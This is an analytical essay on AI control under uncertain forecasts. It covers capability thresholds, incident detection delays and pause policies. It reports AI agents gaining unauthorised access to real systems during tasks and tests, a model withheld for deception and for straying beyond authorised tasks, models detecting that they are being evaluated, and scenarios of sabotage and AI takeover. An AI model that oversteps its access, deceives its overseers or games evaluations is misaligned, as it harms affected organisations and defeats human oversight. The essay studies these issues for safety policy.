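The immediate damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Kobie (2026) reports the prime minister's criticism of the company's delay in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

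At least three of the four requirements failed here. The agent pursued its task in a way that neither OpenAI nor the law allowed. OpenAI didn't observe this for weeks. PM&C found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for a novel incident like this one, so officials were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

Anthropic took even longer to find one of its own incidents. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these cases. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts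 found no other case as severe.

The four cases in 481 million all came from tests that one outside partner had built, with the same kind of mistake in the setup. The low rate is therefore a poor guide to how often Claude would do this elsewhere. The shared mistake suggests that correcting a single cause could prevent many failures at once.

In October the company reported further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their real-world impact as minimal and says they were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That seems reasonable for the cases described. But the companies chose what to search for and assessed the damage themselves, and the published list leaves out any incidents that nobody has found.

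### When a wrong forecast undermines a safeguard

Accurate prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature and turns on the heater when the room gets cold, so an unexpectedly cold night usually makes no difference. Meteorologists can often forecast a hurricane days ahead, but they can't control it.

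The thermostat still depends on its designers' assumptions that the sensor measures the room's temperature, that turning on the heater warms the room, and that the heater is strong enough. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a good controller needs a model of whatever it controls. Forecast errors are dangerous only when those assumptions stop being true.

The same distinction applies to AI. Forecasters were wrong by tens of percentage points about FrontierMath, but no safeguard depended on AI being bad at those problems. The exception is for people who had planned to start worrying when AI solved a famous mathematical problem, because their safeguard relied partly on the forecast of when that would happen.

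Anthropic's test incidents involved a false belief of the dangerous kind. The evaluators believed that the tests were cut off from the internet, and told Claude so. As is standard in such tests, they also ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards that released versions have, so neither network isolation nor safeguards were in place. Correctly checking the network connection would have prevented the incidents, which even a perfect forecast of Claude's hacking ability would not have done.

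A surprise is evidence of weak control only if it would be more likely where control is weak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's safeguards are inadequate. If an unexpectedly high mathematics score is equally likely whether or not they are, the chance stays at 10%. Now suppose the company discovers a hacking ability that its tests should have revealed earlier. If this had a 60% chance of happening with inadequate safeguards and a 20% chance with good ones, then

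$$\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.2}=25\%.$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why a list of missed forecasts usually isn't enough to infer a loss of control. Anyone making that inference also needs to say which safeguard relied on each forecast.

One kind of surprise does recur. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a language model's overall loss falls predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear without warning. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved under 1% of three-digit additions. A version with 13 billion solved 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, solved 80%.

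Part of that jump comes from the scoring, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If answers have three digits and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 8% to 80% when the share of correct digits rises from 43% to 93%. The underlying skill may have improved fairly smoothly. Smooth improvement helps a forecaster only if someone thought to measure the skill in advance, and nobody can list every ability a model might acquire.

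Developers can't use the predicted loss of their next model to work out which abilities they will have to guard against. They have to test the model after training and keep monitoring it once people start using it in ways the tests didn't cover. A safeguard that assumes the model will lack a particular ability is fragile even when the overall forecast is accurate.

### How speed leaves less time for correction

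A control loop that worked well in 2024 can be too slow in 2026 without having changed. Let $\tau$ be the time between a failure and its correction, and let $d$ be the doubling time of some measure of AI's abilities. While people are still correcting the failure, that measure grows by a factor of

$$2^{\tau/d}.$$

The Australian government first received word of the Medicare breach after 83 days. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of 1.3 in that time, and if they double every 3.6 months, by 1.7. For Anthropic's January incident, which took about seven months to find, the factors are 2 and almost 4. By the time investigators could study what an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done, they were learning about a system well behind the current ones. (Time horizons are only a rough guide here, since a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into more dangerous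 behaviour.)

The ratio $\tau/d$ matters more than the speed of progress alone. If AI doubles the speed of progress but also halves the time people need to correct failures, the growth during each correction stays the same. AI has already made some corrections faster. In a large search by Anthropic, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged for closer reading, which would take one person about 380 working years at five minutes each.

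Anthropic was relying on Claude to find Claude's misbehaviour, which is a weakness because a reviewer with the same blind spot as the model it reviews will miss the same things. The search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but this doesn't show how many unknown ones it missed.

Other steps don't get faster when AI does. Australian officials took nine days to pass the news from one agency to the prime minister's office, and the government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A company can install a fix overnight, but it may still have to persuade a customer, a regulator or its own managers that the fix is needed.

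People can sometimes avoid the delay by deciding on a response in advance. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. New rules afterwards included circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. A similar rule could suspend an AI agent as soon as it tries to enter a system outside its task. But an agent's unauthorised action may be harder to detect than a fall in price, because it can look much like ordinary work. A rule strict enough to catch every such action would also stop many harmless ones, and staff might soon turn it off.

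### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, believes that correction could soon come too late. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By this he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*.

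A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

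The warning combines a capability forecast with a judgment about control. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover about 30% of the time. His figure for unslowed development is higher than 10%, so the implied share is higher too. Much of the disagreement about his warning could therefore be about either the forecast or the judgment, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the other.

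Most of what changed the board member's mind seems to concern how soon powerful AI will arrive. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR's finding about Anthropic, which are good reasons to expect powerful AI sooner. But even if they made superintelligence certain within the year, his 10% estimate would rise only to about 30%, unless they also showed that such a system would be harder to control than he had thought.

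Christiano argues separately for the second number, and his arguments closely match the requirements of control. He doubts that companies and governments would notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. The Medicare timeline supports this doubt. He also thinks slowing down may badly hurt companies. If their security is weak, a rival could steal a powerful model or the methods behind it and race ahead while they wait. A company in that position can still change its goals in principle, as the Swiss air force could have flown at night, but it may not do so in practice.

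He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he says would take at least months and possibly six to 12. He admits that few people agree. The proposal would reduce the downsides of a later pause, so it is useful even to someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely than he does. But it would also delay any benefits from better algorithms, and it would work poorly if only some developers took part.

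Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, worried about the difference in ability and compared people supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. He said there are few examples in nature of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*). Human organisations offer some counterexamples. Hospital managers can't perform surgery, but they decide which surgeons to employ and what those surgeons may do. Their control depends on surgeons wanting to keep their jobs and on other surgeons being able to judge the results. Nobody yet knows how to create equivalent conditions for an AI that outperforms every available judge.

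### Control based on observed behaviour

A sceptic can reply that control doesn't have to rest on any predictions. Developers can test a model, give it little access at first, extend that access as its record improves, and take it away if the model misbehaves. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview roughly followed this pattern. On this view, forecasters could be wrong about every date and people would still be safe, as long as nobody relied on a model before observing it.

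Before Christiano's warning, Narayanan and Kapoor took a related position in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. They also warned that drastic measures would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. But they were describing advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined. Their argument therefore doesn't cover what would happen if Christiano's capability forecast came true.

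Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, shows a limit of testing. It behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected users to talk to it for more than a few turns. Observed behaviour is a good guide only to similar situations. A more capable model will have access to more situations, including some that testers can't safely recreate, such as a real chance to seize control of a company's computers.

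A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and of monitoring among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control. Monitoring such a model more closely would lengthen its record of good behaviour without making that record more informative. Developers would need a way to check whether the model had detected the monitoring.

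The sceptic's reply is strongest where mistakes are small and people can recover from them. Every incident described here was of that kind, and each led its developer to search its records or change its tests. The reply is weakest for the takeover Christiano fears, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson afterwards. People who expect many small failures before any large one have good reason to trust gradual correction, but only if the small failures are found in time.

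Developers could directly measure how well they detect violations by their AI agents, even without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. A company could plant harmless, known violations among its agents' real activity, without telling the staff or AI systems that monitor it, and record how many they find and how long they take. If they found nearly all the planted violations within an hour, the case for relying on observed behaviour would be much stronger than it was in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to find real ones.

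## Safety thresholds when forecasts are wrong

A developer can avoid relying on a forecast date by tying safeguards to what its models can already do. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. If progress is faster than expected, models reach the threshold earlier and the promise takes effect earlier. A safeguard promised for a fixed date, such as January 2028, would be too late if the dangerous capability arrived in 2026 and years too early if it arrived in 2035.

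This works only if the developer can tell when it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has found that hard with its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that can be crossed in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress", it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

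Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends heavily on the baseline. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and also twice as fast as Anthropic would now expect without AI's help. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it because METR estimated that the pace had doubled. But METR's central figures imply that progress was only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which falls slightly short of the second requirement, though the uncertainty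 is large enough that Anthropic may have met it.

Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded cases in which progress is steady but would be much slower without AI, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Three months of changing answers

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic told investors with what it told the public as it prepared to sell shares. The table also includes METR's view.

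| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | Amended share filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | Safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
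| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models |

Anthropic was less certain in private than in the August report. According to Brinsa, it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

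The difference between 2 and METR's figure of 1.97 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the evidence. A threshold still requires a yes-or-no answer, and with a measurement this imprecise, that answer depends largely on who makes the judgment and which kind of mistake they would rather make.

The November announcement doesn't contradict the safety report for Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic may expect its next models to bring the doubling. Letting expectations count has an advantage, because an acceleration shows up in a benchmark trend only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had missed an earlier acceleration until after it happened. But letting expectations count also makes a threshold meant to replace forecasts rely on one. Anthropic hasn't said publicly which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or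 when. It also redacted the forecasts that METR saw, so outsiders can't check later how accurate they were.

Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and report the results publicly. An outside expert must review a heavily redacted risk report if it covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its announcement on future models, so it is unclear whether any current model triggers that requirement.

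Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. They matched each capability level with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic abandoned this approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones.

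### What a threshold leaves to forecasting

Developers who use capability thresholds still have to forecast how long a safeguard takes to build and how far models may advance between tests. Suppose the time horizon of a developer's models has to double five times to reach a threshold, and the safeguard takes a year to build. The developer will reach the threshold in 35 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, the older estimate cited in *METR Time Horizons*, and in 18 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated.

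A developer who trusts the slower estimate and begins work a year before the forecast date starts in month 23 and has the safeguard ready in month 35. If the faster estimate is right, work starts five months after the crossing, which leaves 17 months without protection.

The developer could instead start when tests show that the model is close to the threshold. At the slower rate, a year is about 1.7 doublings, so work would start when 1.7 doublings remain. At the faster rate, those doublings take only about six months, so the safeguard is six months late instead of 17. It's still late because the developer had to guess how long the last doublings would take.

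Infrequent testing adds to the delay. If tests are six months apart, a model may pass the starting point just after one test, and nobody will notice until the next. The table shows when the safeguard is ready relative to the crossing.

| When work starts | Seven months per doubling | 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A year before the forecast date | On time | 17 months late |
| When 1.7 doublings remain | On time | 6 months late |
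| The same, with tests six months apart | Up to 6 months late | Up to 12 months late |
| Immediately | 23 months early | 6 months early |

To guarantee that the safeguard is ready in time at the faster rate, the developer must allow 12 months to build it and six for the gap between tests. The model's time horizon doubles five times in those 18 months, so work has to start when the horizon is one thirty-second of the threshold.

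Real models also improve in jumps. If a threshold had fallen between the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, no intermediate model would have given warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges in its limitations section that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Some safeguards need almost no lead time. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after internal tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

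OpenAI tested a finished model and could withhold it immediately, so it didn't need to forecast when a model like this would appear. Withholding it also seems to have set OpenAI back only modestly, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Withholding a model from release works less well when the danger comes from using it inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't plan to release its stronger "Model 2" but was not slowing development broadly. Not releasing the model keeps it away from outside criminals but does little to prevent it from speeding up AI research or sabotaging the training of its successors, since both can happen without a public release. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to come mostly from systems used inside AI companies.

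A test of one model also can't show whether progress has doubled. To find that out, Anthropic has to compare several models over time and estimate what would have happened without AI. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that tests can stop a flawed release, but weak evidence that they can detect an acceleration early enough.

### Earlier triggers and wider margins

Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger less demanding safeguards. METR made a related request for more leading indicators after reviewing the company's February risk report. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

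Early triggers can cause false alarms. Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company downgraded it to a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought abilities at that level required stronger safeguards. The correction was reasonable, but a company can make the same argument when the danger is real. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, though he would prefer them to honour it. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, so he thinks their judgment will matter more than the wording in both cases.

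Wider margins have a similar weakness. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between tested models and dangerous ones. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for 2020 to 2025, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. At double the rate of progress, it takes four and a half months. A fixed margin therefore gives developers less time when progress is faster, which is when they need more. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise buffer.

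More frequent testing would help, but it can leave too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic used to require a full assessment after three months of improvements to a model's later training, and extended this to six months for that reason. A developer could avoid part of this trade-off by running a few quick tests every week and doing the full assessment only on models that do unexpectedly well on them.

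### What outside evaluators can add

An outside evaluator has less reason than the company to decide that a threshold doesn't count. METR, for example, told the public in its review that the August estimate was closer to two than Anthropic's wording suggested.

Evaluators often depend on the company they evaluate for access and permission to publish. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, interviewed one employee and had ten business days to run its own tests. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review, but reviewers who know about a veto may still write more cautiously.

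Outside review is also slow. METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the date the risk report covered. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons more than double in that time. The review could correct the record, but it came too late to affect how Anthropic used those models in the summer. Evaluators who work inside the company all year, as some METR staff now do, could shorten this delay, but they would probably find it harder to stay independent of colleagues they see every day.

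### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of text prediction, as a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki had published its history at OpenAI.

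A shared limit would address the worry that a careful company falls behind. Perplexity also has practical advantages. Developers can measure it before a model's later training, and it tends to follow smoother curves than benchmark scores, so a company would usually know in advance that it was approaching a limit.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected four days later that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable. Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 supports this, because a perplexity limit would not have detected the 22-point gap between their capability scores. If Anthropic's index uses a comparable scale, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025.

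Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards reinforcement learning. To stay under a limit, a company could make its model look worse at prediction than it is by leaving text like the test's out of the training data, then teach the model the missing skills later. Combining perplexity with capability tests would make this harder, though companies would then have to agree on the tests and keep replacing those that models had saturated. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so the two companies seem to disagree more about the measure than about the value of coordinating.

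### Pausing until the safeguard is ready

A pause can make up for a wrong forecast. In the lead-time example, a developer who started work on the safeguard a year before the forecast date would have to pause for 17 months at the threshold, and one who waited for a test result would have to pause for about six. The mistake would then cause a delay instead of leaving a dangerous model without a safeguard, provided the developer noticed that the model had crossed the threshold and used the pause to finish the safeguard.

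Anthropic has said an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing", as CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) gives the conditions as agreement among global peers and a way to enforce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing as a statement that it won't slow down alone. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself.

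Financial obligations make it even harder for one company to pause alone. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company with obligations that large needs revenue from better models to meet them.

Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Whether the promise applies therefore depends on a forecast of what competitors are about to build. Competitors keep their strongest models secret, so clear evidence will be rare. The promise also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

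### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on stopping dangerous AI at a threshold. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk and call for policies that reduce uncertainty about AI. Resilience is society's ability to absorb damage and recover from it, whatever its cause or timing. They also warn against drastic measures, which they think could worsen more ordinary harms, such as inequality.

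The exact date a dangerous capability arrives matters less for protections that are useful whenever it arrives. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software, each repair was useful whether attackers got a similar model in three months or three years. Better detection of disease outbreaks would help against both engineered and ordinary pathogens.

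Resilience still takes time to build. Anthropic's threshold concerns automated research, which the company worries would make every other threat arrive very quickly. Hospitals and software companies might then have only months for work they had expected to spread over years. Resilience also offers little protection against a takeover that people couldn't recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that prospect too speculative to guide policy, so their case is strongest for the wide range of harms that societies can survive.

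### The cost of being early or late

A simple model shows how a planner could choose a completion date when the arrival date is uncertain. Suppose each month that a finished safeguard sits unused costs $c_e$, and each month that a dangerous model operates without it costs $c_l$. Let $F$ be the probability that the capability has arrived by the completion date. Moving that date back by a month saves $c_e$ if the capability hasn't arrived and costs $c_l$ if it has. The best date is where the two balance:

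$$c_e(1-F)=c_l F,\qquad F=\frac{c_e}{c_e+c_l}.$$

If a month without the safeguard is nine times as bad as an idle month, $F$ is 10%. The developer should then finish by the date that has a 10% chance of being too late, rather than by the median forecast date.

Applying this rule is expensive when forecasts span a wide range of dates. In April 2025, one version of the *AI 2027* model had a median of August 2027 for a superhuman coder, with a 10% chance of one by October 2025. Anyone who applied the rule would have had six months to finish a safeguard, which would probably have sat unused for at least 14 months. The decision could still have been sound, since insurance is often worth buying even when nothing happens. But a company that pays for several such safeguards will want to know that they would have worked.

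Another assumption in the model is that harm builds up month by month. A takeover could do all its damage in the first month, which would justify an even earlier date. But a safeguard designed too early may not suit the AI that eventually arrives, and the developer would then have to build another.

Activity logs and better security are fairly cheap and also help against human intruders, so a developer has little reason to wait for a threshold before adopting them. A pause is expensive from the first day, which is a reason to save it for when tests show danger or a necessary safeguard isn't ready. Preparing for a pause is much cheaper, and companies could agree now on what would trigger one, who would verify it, and what work they would have to finish before resuming.
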